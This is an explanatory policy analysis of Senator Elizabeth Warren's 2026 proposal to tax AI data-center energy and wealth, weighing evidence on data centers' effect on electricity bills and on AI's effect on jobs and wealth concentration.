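# Elizabeth Warren's May 2026 call to "tax AI and invest in people": what it proposes and how to judge it

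## What Warren asked for and what she left open

In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, an opinion article published in Time magazine on May 27, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed a federal tax on the energy used by data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run software. The ones that run artificial intelligence use a great deal of electricity. Warren also wants a stronger minimum tax on very large corporations, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a tax on wealth. The money would go to health care, education, jobs and unemployment insurance.

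Warren is a Democrat in a Senate with a Republican majority. According to her office, she is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Banking, Housing and Urban Affairs Committee and also sits on the Finance Committee, which handles tax bills. She can offer amendments in Finance, but Ron Wyden of Oregon leads the committee's Democrats. He is also interested in taxing tech companies, to pay for a wage-security program for people who lose jobs to AI, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Any such tax would also need Republican votes, or a different majority. Among Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad", while Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, said a tax would slow American development and send it elsewhere.

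### The argument in her order

Warren argues that the economy already funnels wealth to the very rich and that AI threatens to widen the gap. She writes that AI is creating dozens of tech billionaires while companies cite it as a reason for layoffs. Because many Americans get health insurance through an employer, a layoff can leave a family without coverage as well as wages. She also says data centers are pushing up utility bills, by as much as 267% over five years for families who live near large ones. She warns that enthusiasm for AI may be inflating a financial bubble, which could hurt even people whose jobs AI doesn't affect.

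Big Tech chief executives predict that AI will soon automate most white-collar tasks, though Warren concedes that "some of this may be hyperbole". The day before she made this concession, as Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, had also begun to say that automation might expand the work people do.

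Warren argues that any response to AI must include changes to the tax code. She also wants regulation against the worst harms, such as cyberattacks, as well as action on AI's demand for energy and more scrutiny of private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks), which finances many AI deals.

She introduces the spending before the taxes, and at first she makes it conditional. She argues that if millions of people lose their jobs, the country will need universal health care, and that if AI transforms work, it will need free education, apprenticeships, better unemployment insurance and a jobs guarantee (a public promise of work for anyone who wants it). By the end of the article she has dropped these conditions, and she says taxing AI would make it possible to have health care as a right and a good job for every American. Without the conditions, these programs would cost money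 every year, whether or not mass layoffs came.

Companies pay payroll taxes on their workers and get tax breaks when they invest in technology. Warren calls this "a tax penalty for hiring human beings" and says it encourages companies to replace people with AI. In response, she would raise taxes on corporations and capital gains, close loopholes, and strengthen the corporate minimum tax, a 15% federal tax on the profits that very large companies report to shareholders. She helped pass that tax in 2022.

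Warren turns next to the wealth tax, a yearly tax on what a person owns. AI founders get rich through the rising value of their shares, and the United States taxes income but not wealth, so she argues they can pay lower rates than the workers they fire. She turns to AI companies themselves only after that, proposing a "reasonable excise tax" on the energy data centers use. She says the country could impose it and stay competitive in AI, but offers no evidence.

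Warren's last argument is that the public helped make AI possible and so deserves a share of its success. Developers trained it on people's creative work, federal research money paid for part of the science, and data centers stand on American land and draw on a shared grid. This argument would hold even if nobody lost a job, and in that respect it is the strongest in the article. But it is very broad, since much the same reasoning could justify taxing drug and oil companies. It also doesn't single out an energy tax. Use of the grid points toward one, but use of people's writing and art would better justify a charge on data or revenue, and public research funding might justify public ownership of shares in AI companies.

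### Where "break society" and "permanent underclass" come from

The two most quoted phrases in the article are not Warren's. She attributes both to "tech executives" and names none of them.

The phrase "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks of powerful AI. The essay describes an economy that grows by 10–20% a year and is rapidly being taken over by AI, with single individuals holding appreciable fractions of national output. Amodei argued that concentrated wealth would then be a greater worry than discouraging innovation. His fear was mainly political. He argued that democracy depends on ordinary people being necessary to the economy, and that if they no longer were, a small group could control government policy while everyone else lost their leverage. For scale, he cited John D. Rockefeller's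 fortune, which was about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk, at roughly $700 billion, had already passed it.

Warren quotes Amodei accurately but leaves out the scenario attached to the quotation. The omission doesn't grossly distort his view, because he also wrote that wealth concentration was already at historically unprecedented levels. He supports her case more than she indicates. He called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, and warned billionaires that if they refused to back a good version they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". But he also listed data-center bans and "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the remedies that would miss the real problem, which leaves open what he would think of a well-designed wealth tax.

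"Permanent underclass" is harder to define. The word "underclass" goes back to the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who used it in 1962 for Americans whom economic change had left without steady work. Permanence was part of the idea from early on. TIME's *Destitute and desperate in the land of plenty*, an article much older than Warren's, described the underclass as people stuck "more or less permanently" at the bottom.

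The AI version is Silicon Valley slang. Sun (2026) explained the theory behind it in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay for The New York Times. The theory is that people have a short time left to build wealth before AI and robots can replace human labor entirely, and that everyone will then stay in whatever class they are in. Sun added that most economists and AI experts do not expect this to happen. When she asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether he did, he called it "basically a societal choice".

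Nobody seems to know who coined the phrase "permanent underclass." Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* traced it through social media and found that technologists and business leaders were using it during 2025, before Kyle Chayka's article in The New Yorker brought it to a wider public. Chayka linked the idea to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, who appears never to have used the phrase in public. Pulsar sells this kind of social-media analysis, and its method is better at showing how a phrase spread than who coined it.

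Amodei's essay again comes closest to supporting Warren's attribution. He wrote that AI was advancing from the bottom of the ability range upward, so it might displace people according to their intellectual ability, which retraining cannot easily change. He feared those people could form "an unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'". He did not write "permanent", and he was describing a group defined by ability, whereas the slang divides owners of capital from everybody else. Neither Sun nor Pulsar names an executive who gave the warning in the words Warren quotes. Readers can treat the phrase as good evidence of the industry's mood, but only weak evidence of what will happen.

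### The tax terms behind the proposal

An excise tax is a tax on a particular good, service or activity, such as the existing federal taxes on gasoline, cigarettes and airline tickets. The tax base is what the tax is measured on, which here would be energy. Suppose Congress charged one cent per kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill. A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so it would owe $8.76 million in tax.

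It would owe that sum whether or not it made a profit, which is one reason the choice of tax base matters. In January, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and most other companies that only build AI models as "hugely unprofitable". A tax on profit would have collected little from them then, while a tax on energy would have applied to the data centers they depend on.

Payroll taxes are taxes on wages that fund Social Security and Medicare. An employer pays 7.65% of most wages and withholds the same amount from the worker's pay. A deduction is a cost that a company may subtract from its income before calculating its tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a $100 deduction saves $21. Companies can deduct both wages and equipment, so Warren's complaint about the tax code depends on the payroll tax and on how quickly companies may deduct what they buy.

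A capital gain is the rise in value of something a person owns, such as shares. The federal government generally taxes the gain only when the owner sells, and the top rate on assets held longer than a year is lower than the top rate on salaries. A founder whose shares rise by a billion dollars owes no income tax on the increase if they sell none of them. Raising the capital gains rate would not change that, but a wealth tax would apply to the unsold shares, which is why Warren asks for both.

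Economists use "incidence" to mean who bears the cost of a tax, which may not be whoever pays it to the government. A cloud company facing the $8.76 million bill could accept lower profits, charge its customers more, or put its next data center in another country. If it built abroad, some of the loss would fall on local builders and landowners. Warren writes as if trillion-dollar companies would bear the cost, and she may be right, but she does not make the case. Two days after her article, City Journal's *Elizabeth Warren’s AI Tax Mistake* (2026) objected that she would be taxing the infrastructure that makes AI useful.

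### What a drafter would still need

Warren gives no numbers for any of the taxes. She does not say how far corporate or capital gains rates should rise, or how she would strengthen the minimum tax. For the wealth tax a drafter could at least start from the bills she introduced in earlier Congresses. The data-center tax is the least developed of the four, and turning it into law would mean settling the following:

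- The rate. "Reasonable" could mean a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour or several cents, and the revenue would vary by the same multiple even if no company changed its behavior.

- The threshold. Warren wants the tax to focus on companies that can afford it, and she also wants bigger data centers to pay more. Those are different tests. A start-up that rents one enormous site meets the size test without being rich, while a trillion-dollar company could spread its computing over many smaller buildings. It is also unclear whether bigger sites should pay a higher rate or simply pay more because they use more, as they would under any flat tax.

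- Who owes the tax. The owner of the building, the company that operates it and the customer whose software runs there may be three separate firms. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a catalog from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, names operators, owners, investors and cloud providers as the possible payers of data-center taxes.

- What counts as an AI data center. Warren writes "AI data centers" in some sentences and "data centers" in others. One building can run a chatbot and store hospital records.

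- What counts as energy. Utilities already meter the electricity they sell, but some data centers generate their own power on site, often from gas. A tax on purchased electricity alone would give the others a reason to follow.

- A revenue estimate. Nobody can produce one without a rate and a base, so the article gives a reader no way to tell whether the tax would pay for a national health program or a small apprenticeship scheme.

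- A bill. Warren cites none, and a month later Roll Call still traced the excise tax to her op-ed. The Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, so she would need a partner there. Representative Greg Casar of Texas published his own call to tax AI the next day, though he would tax tokens, the small units of data an AI model processes.

Warren also leaves the list open, urging readers to consider "even bigger and bolder proposals", including some that sound radical today, without naming any. Ramzanali's catalog shows the range of options. It lists ten for data centers, including a tax on their electricity, as well as a windfall profits tax, a robot tax on employers, and public ownership. He recommends no single approach. A legislator who endorsed Warren's position as written would be agreeing to its general direction without knowing how far she means to go.

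### The questions to answer

A reader can accept Warren's diagnosis and reject the electricity tax, or doubt the diagnosis and still want the revenue, so it helps to judge the parts separately, roughly as follows.

1. Have data centers raised household electricity bills, and does the 267% figure measure that?
2. Is AI already destroying jobs and concentrating wealth, or are these still mostly forecasts?
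3. Does the tax code really favor equipment over workers, given that companies deduct the cost of both?
4. What base, rate and threshold would make a tax on data-center electricity workable, and how much would it raise?
5. Would the tax slow the spread of AI to ordinary firms and people, as City Journal contends?
6. Is electricity a better thing to tax than AI companies' revenue or the output of their models?
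7. Could a wealth tax reach AI fortunes, many of which consist of shares in companies that do not trade on a stock exchange?
8. Would all of these taxes together come close to paying for the programs Warren wants?

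## Checking the claim about electricity bills

Warren's 267% figure for electricity costs near large data centers comes from a 2025 Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which utilities pay for power before they add the cost of delivering it. The figure is the top of the range and doesn't measure what families pay. Data centers have probably raised household bills in some places, especially in the mid-Atlantic states, but by much less than 267%.

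### What the 267% measured

Bloomberg reviewed electricity prices at tens of thousands of locations across the country and found that some wholesale prices near data centers had risen by as much as 267% in five years, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). The data came from Grid Status, an energy analytics firm. Tom's Hardware's *Data center boom sends some wholesale electricity prices soaring up to 267%* noted that utilities do not necessarily pass wholesale increases on to customers. Futurism gave the starting year as 2020 and described people within 50 miles of data centers as the worst affected.

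The comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand and natural gas was unusually cheap, so almost any later price looks high beside it. Fuel costs and power plant closures also affect prices near data centers, so the data centers may not have caused the increases there.

Bloomberg did find households struggling with electricity costs. Tom's Hardware repeats the cases of a man living on disability payments whose electricity costs rose by 80% in three years and a woman in Arlington, Virginia, whose bill jumped by more than 25%. Those increases are painful but far below 267%, and two households can't show what is typical. A legislator who wants to keep Warren's number could accurately say that wholesale power prices at some locations near data centers rose by as much as 267% between 2020 and 2025.

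### How a wholesale price reaches a bill

Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates and the Role of Data Centers*, explain how power markets work. In states with competitive wholesale markets, a price reaches a household roughly as follows:

1. The grid operator ranks power plants' offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts as many as it needs to meet demand. The last plant accepted sets the price for all of them. Where transmission lines are congested, the local price rises above the price elsewhere.

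2. Some regions also hold capacity auctions, which pay plants for promising to be available when demand peaks in a future year.

3. The utility buys power for all its customers, often partly under contracts that fix the price in advance, and spreads the cost across its territory.

4. It then adds the cost of transmission lines, local wires, staff and taxes, plus a profit. State regulators must approve the delivery rates, which takes time.

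In much of the South and West, the local utility owns the power plants as well as the wires, and regulators set its rates based on its costs. A jump in wholesale prices therefore affects households there less.

Suppose a household uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and pays the May 2025 national average of 17.47 cents for each, as reported in Axios' *Electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). Its monthly bill is $157. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses a rule of thumb from government data that energy makes up about half of the retail price. By that rule, about $79 of the bill pays for energy and the rest for everything else.

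If the price of that power rose by 267% and the utility passed on the full increase, the power would cost $289 and the whole bill would be $367. That is a rise of 134%, half of Warren's figure. It also assumes that the utility buys all its power at the worst location on the map, which no utility does.

Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2–6% on average nationwide. By the same rule, that adds 1–3% to retail prices, or roughly $1.60 to $4.70 a month for this household.

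### Why new demand can also lower bills

Much of the cost of a grid is fixed. For example, a utility that spends $600 million a year on its network and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours would have to charge 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. If data centers buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the existing network can serve them, the same $600 million is spread over 12 billion kilowatt-hours and the charge falls to 5 cents. But if the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new lines and substations, and divides the cost evenly, the charge rises to 6.7 cents. Any additional spending above $120 million a year would push the charge above the original 6 cents.

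Whether data centers help or hurt other customers therefore depends on how much spare capacity a grid has and who pays for additions. New demand also raises the price of power, at least until someone builds more power plants, and the higher price can cancel out any savings on the cost of power lines.

### What the national studies found

The most favorable result for data centers comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* by Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026). Two of the three work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. Their analysis had to account for how developers choose where to build. If developers pick states where they expect power to stay cheap, a simple comparison will make data centers look like the cause of low prices when they aren't.

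To estimate how data centers affect electricity prices, the paper uses the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates and data centers tend to follow the cables, so the plan partly predicts where data centers were built. The paper argues that the plan has no other connection to today's electricity prices after adjusting for population and economic output. With this method, it estimates that doubling a state's data-center capacity between 2015 and 2024 lowered household electricity prices by 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 12.1%.

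The result is less solid than the interval suggests. Planned highways predict data centers only loosely, and the method cannot control for every fixed difference between states. The study's simpler regressions within states and regions, and its test of year-to-year changes, gave effects close to zero. The study is good evidence that data centers did not cause a large nationwide increase in electricity prices through 2024, but weaker evidence that they lowered prices. It also warns that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect.

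A study by Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California used data from individual utilities instead of states. Hiatt and Mark Mills summarized it in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief for the National Center for Energy Analytics. Doubling a utility's data-center capacity was associated with a 0.62% rise in household electricity prices, or less than $1 a month. The increase appeared mainly among rural cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no significant increase at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers. These findings don't establish cause, and Hiatt and Mills acknowledge that fast-growing areas may attract data centers and have higher prices for unrelated reasons.

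Kay and colleagues instead built an hour-by-hour model of the country's power plants, removed the data centers' demand, and recalculated the cost of meeting the remaining demand. The model holds the supply of plants fixed and ignores the cost of wires, so it includes the upward pressure on prices but not the savings from sharing fixed costs. The effect exceeded 10% of the wholesale price in the region covering Virginia and the Carolinas. It was less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour in Texas, which has far more data centers than most states but has also added supply quickly.

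Together, these studies suggest that the national effect through 2024 was probably small, but it is unclear whether it raised or lowered prices. They are a poor guide to later years. Household electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). Google's charitable arm helped fund that paper, a Columbia University survey of existing research. Kay and colleagues project that data centers could raise wholesale prices by about 20% by 2028 if construction is moderate, and by 50% if developers build everything they have proposed and use it heavily.

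Electricity may not stay cheap even in Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects there and finds that, in one representative case, they would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs by 2030, or about $15 a month for the household above.

### The strongest evidence is in the mid-Atlantic

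PJM Interconnection runs the grid for Washington, DC, and 13 states, including Virginia, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Data centers affect household bills most clearly through its capacity auctions. The auction price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the following year. The next three auctions all cleared at $325 or more, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and temporary caps kept prices from going higher.

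The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. It puts data centers' total over four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46.2% of all capacity charges. Beer and colleagues had reason to find a smaller effect because the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for their work, but they still concluded that growth in demand, primarily from data centers, explained about half of the jump between the 2024 and 2025 delivery years. Other causes included market rule changes and plant retirements.

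For the first part of 2026, the monitor put the capacity cost of data centers at $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour. That was 9% of the wholesale price of power in PJM (Utility Dive, 2026). If a utility passed this cost on in full and evenly, the example household would pay about $9.40 more a month. This estimate excludes any effect data centers had on energy prices or transmission charges.

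Data centers did not cause all of PJM's price increase, however. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* gives the total wholesale cost as $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Capacity accounted for only about a third of that increase.

Much of the capacity cost comes from data centers that haven't been built yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor traced $6.5 billion of the cost in the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones still to be built. PJM has to secure power years ahead, so customers can end up paying for demand that is only forecast.

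### Why a comparison of states can miss this

Independent Women, a conservative advocacy group, rejects both reasons it sees behind Warren's tax. On health care, it prefers benefits workers can carry from job to job. On electricity, it says data centers are not driving up prices. For this it relies on *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?* (Pyle and Simmons, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank.

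Pyle and Simmons found that electricity averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centers and 14.39 cents in the rest. But Warren's claim is about prices going up, and comparing price levels can't test that. The same paper also compares price increases, though Independent Women leaves this comparison out. From 2015 to 2025, prices rose by 36.3% in the ten states and by 28.1% elsewhere. The difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove Warren right, but with only 50 states, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

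The paper also counts a small server building the same as a giant AI campus. Its average prices are well below the household price that Axios reported, which suggests they include the cheaper power that factories and offices buy.

The main problem is that states are the wrong unit to compare, and better data would not fix that. If one household in ten pays 20% more, the state average rises by only 2%, and ordinary changes in fuel or storm costs can hide that. Power also crosses state lines, so a data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price that a family in New Jersey pays. Comparing the two states can therefore make data centers look harmless or even helpful.

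USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) found no significant relationship between a state's data-center capacity and its household price increases from 2022 to 2025. Virginia's prices rose less than average. But New Jersey and Washington, DC, which share the PJM grid with Virginia, were among the three places with the largest increases. Government-funded research that USAFacts cites found the same regional exception, with PJM's capacity auction helping to push up retail prices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

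The effect is larger in local studies. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis in which wholesale prices near data centers were up to 20% higher than in places more than 150 miles away. This is also a wholesale figure, but it compares locations at the same time, so it is a better guide than the 267% figure.

Independent Women makes a stronger argument about local taxes. It says data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, bring in more than $26 in revenue for every dollar of public services they use, and that residents' property taxes have fallen. A family there could save more in taxes than it loses to a higher power bill, but a family in New Jersey would pay the higher capacity charge and get none of Loudoun's tax revenue.

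### Making data centers pay their own grid costs

The obvious answer to the complaint that households are paying for data centers is to change who pays. A utility may charge a data center for its own substation but classify the larger upgrades that support it as improvements for everyone, which all customers pay for. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an estimate that customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centers. Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past, though they accept that the risk is real.

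States have begun to act. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 special electricity tariffs for very large users since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. These can require long contracts, exit fees and minimum payments, so that a utility isn't left with a half-used power line if an AI company changes its plans. Ohio makes large customers pay the full cost of building what they need, according to USAFacts, and Virginia will put them in a separate rate class from the start of 2027.

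The main bill on this issue in Congress is the Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340. Stan (2026), in *House votes on AI data centre energy costs bill*, described it in June as a bipartisan measure to make the largest power users pay the full added cost of grid upgrades built to serve them. It would cover non-residential sites that draw at least 100 megawatts. It builds on a pledge that seven large technology companies signed at the White House in March.

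The bill's weak point is that it amends a 1978 utility law whose standards state regulators must consider but may decline to adopt. The House passed the bill by a wide margin in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). On September 17, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the energy committee, objected. He said it was not enough to tell states to "consider" charging data centers, and he wanted a law "with real teeth", according to International Business Times' *The House Passed a Bill To Curb The Cost Of AI* (2026).

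Heinrich's reading of the bill is fair, but blocking it also had a downside, because even a weak federal standard would have forced every state regulator to examine the question. The objection left the bill stalled in the Senate, with little chance of passing before the November midterms. Senate leaders can still schedule a normal debate and vote, but this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then has to start again.

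Even a binding version might not address most of the problem. In the Texas model, Zhou and colleagues attribute 68% of the added household cost to higher wholesale prices and 32% to transmission charges. If "grid upgrades" means lines and substations, a data center could pay for all of them and still raise everyone's power prices. PJM's capacity charges are also a supply cost. To protect households, the policy would need to cover supply as well, for example by requiring data centers to bring new generation with them. Monitoring Analytics proposes taking data centers' demand out of PJM's capacity auction and buying power for it in a separate one.

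### Why the tax would not lower anyone's bill

Warren's excise tax would send money to the Treasury. A household's bill depends on what its utility spends and how regulators divide that cost among customers, and the tax would change neither. The 100-megawatt data center in the earlier example would pay $8.76 million a year at one cent per kilowatt-hour, but its neighbors would still owe the same capacity and transmission charges.

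Congress could use the revenue for rebates, but Warren would spend it on her social programs. Independent Women is right that she doesn't explain how the money would reach families with high electricity bills.

The tax could help indirectly if it led companies to use less electricity or build fewer data centers, because lower demand would ease wholesale prices, but it would be a blunt way to do that. A flat national rate would charge a data center in Texas as much as one in northern Virginia, although Kay and colleagues found very different effects on prices in the two places. The tax would collect nothing from the planned facilities that accounted for most of the data-center cost in PJM's December 2025 auction, because they don't use power yet. And if a company cut back after its utility had built new lines for it, the remaining customers could pay more, unless the company had signed one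 of the contracts that states now require.

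## Checking the claims about lost jobs and concentrated wealth

Warren's case for new social spending depends on three claims about AI: companies are already cutting staff because of it, far larger losses may come, and the gains will go to a few people. Data through mid-2026 support a narrower version of the first claim. Young people are finding it harder to get hired for work AI does well, probably in part because of AI, but the main studies have not found mass layoffs. The larger losses are still forecasts. AI has made some founders extremely rich, but it hasn't clearly changed how national income is divided between workers and owners.

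### Young people are missing out on jobs more than losing them

In the best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They compared workers by age and by how "exposed" their occupation is, meaning roughly how much of its work AI could do or speed up. Software engineering and customer service are highly exposed. After adjusting for other changes at each employer, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 16% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

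The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* covers millions of workers through June 2026 and puts the gap at 19%. This figure is relative, so if employment of young people in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, the exposed group would be at about 89. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the revision reports no evidence of economy-wide job displacement.

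The gap persists when the economists exclude technology firms and adjust for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they adjust for education. Some of the trends also began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's sample than in national surveys. The economists call their results descriptive, not causal.

Researchers with other data have found much the same pattern:

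- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations are not leaving their jobs faster. They are taking longer to find new ones.

- Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measured exposure by college major (the third author is Lawrence Warren, not the senator). They looked at which occupations each major's graduates used to enter and how exposed those occupations are. The Census Bureau's September 2026 version of *Graduating into Disruption* reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed graduates and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

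- In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms.

- *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes research on résumés, which found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI, compared with other firms, within six quarters of early 2023.

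Household survey data are less alarming. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government survey behind the official unemployment rate to study graduates aged 22–25 in June, July and August 2026. New graduates look for work in those months, and their unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The summer 2026 rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one added almost two points to the rate, but the 2026 increase was still not significant.

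These findings conflict less than they seem to. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the setback doesn't show up in the unemployment rate, but it does in studies of earnings or exposed occupations. The survey also reaches few new graduates each month and could miss a modest effect. Still, if young graduates were losing out as much as some headlines suggest, more of them should be taking jobs that don't require a degree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the share doing so has risen only slightly in three years and is lower than it was after the Great Recession. The institute, which is usually sympathetic to Warren's goals, concludes that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes'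 *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The size of AI's contribution is the hardest part to measure. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond brief, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) studied the falling rate at which unemployed people find work. The drop was steepest among people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI, but there are too few of them to explain the national trend. Less exposed workers account for about half of the decline since mid-2023. Borovičková and Macaluso call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor, which is probably the fairest short summary of the research so far.

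Speeches are likely to cite a larger number. The country has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 growth trend would predict, according to a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown (2026) covered for Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall, so a legislator who described it as 1.5 million jobs lost to AI would be overstating the evidence.

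### Call centers are the clearest case, and even they are mixed

Call centers are the obvious place to check whether chatbots are replacing people. Global call-center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, and the latest drop was the steepest. Revelio's 62 earlier quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, show no year-over-year declines.

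Revelio's more persuasive evidence is a comparison within middle-income countries. Call-center employment there used to rise and fall with other white-collar employment. After ChatGPT appeared, call-center employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing. A general slump doesn't explain that difference, because it would have hurt both.

The Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes much more than call centers, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg (2026) found that overseas call-center employment was still rising in August. Revelio says the global decline began in high-income countries, so companies may be moving some of the remaining work to cheaper places while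 AI reduces the total. An American could therefore lose a call-center job to a chatbot, an overseas worker, or an overseas worker using a chatbot.

Revelio found that only 10.8% of call-center workers in middle-income countries who change jobs move up to technical support, customer success (managing relationships with existing clients), or software and data roles, where median pay rises. Half of those who change jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. If Americans follow the same path, unemployment insurance will miss much of the harm, because it pays people who are out of work, not people who have taken a pay cut.

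### Why a layoff blamed on AI may have another cause

Warren writes that companies are laying off workers "in the name of AI". That is accurate, and more careful than saying AI caused the layoffs. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in their Fortune article *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, point out that announcements of AI layoffs have often come from companies that were in financial distress or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. Bunn is president of the Tax Foundation, a center-right think tank where Muresianu is a senior policy analyst. Executives at such companies have a reason to credit AI, since that sounds better to investors than admitting a hiring mistake. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs but isn't doing the work of the people who were laid off.

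High interest rates are another possible cause of the drop in entry-level hiring. When borrowing becomes expensive, companies put off expansion, and new graduates are affected early because they take time to train. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) drew on the Federal Reserve's regional reports from January, in which businesses described AI's effect on employment as limited. A staffing firm near Boston said that some larger companies had laid off workers to save money and that AI was not a factor.

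Remote work is harder to rule out, because AI can also do many of the jobs that people can do from home. *Execution and Evaluation* cites research in which AI's apparent effect on hiring shrank sharply, often to nothing measurable, once the researchers accounted for remote work. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work. The ADP study reached the opposite conclusion, so economists have not settled this.

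AI can also reduce employment without any company announcing job cuts. In the same Federal Reserve reports, Axios found an IT services firm that had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead. A count of AI layoffs would miss this because the firm laid nobody off. Such counts include people who lost their jobs for other reasons and leave out people who were never hired, who seem to be the larger group.

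### The forecasts and the doubters

The most alarming forecasts come from people who build or finance AI. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Fairlie and Wu record that in 2026 Larry Fink of the investment firm BlackRock worried that new graduates could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession, and that Bill Gates said he was especially worried about young people. Market Realist reported that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, said the country appeared to be approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations". She added that the Fed might not be able to respond to the resulting unemployment without risking inflation. If she is right, more of the response would fall to Congress.

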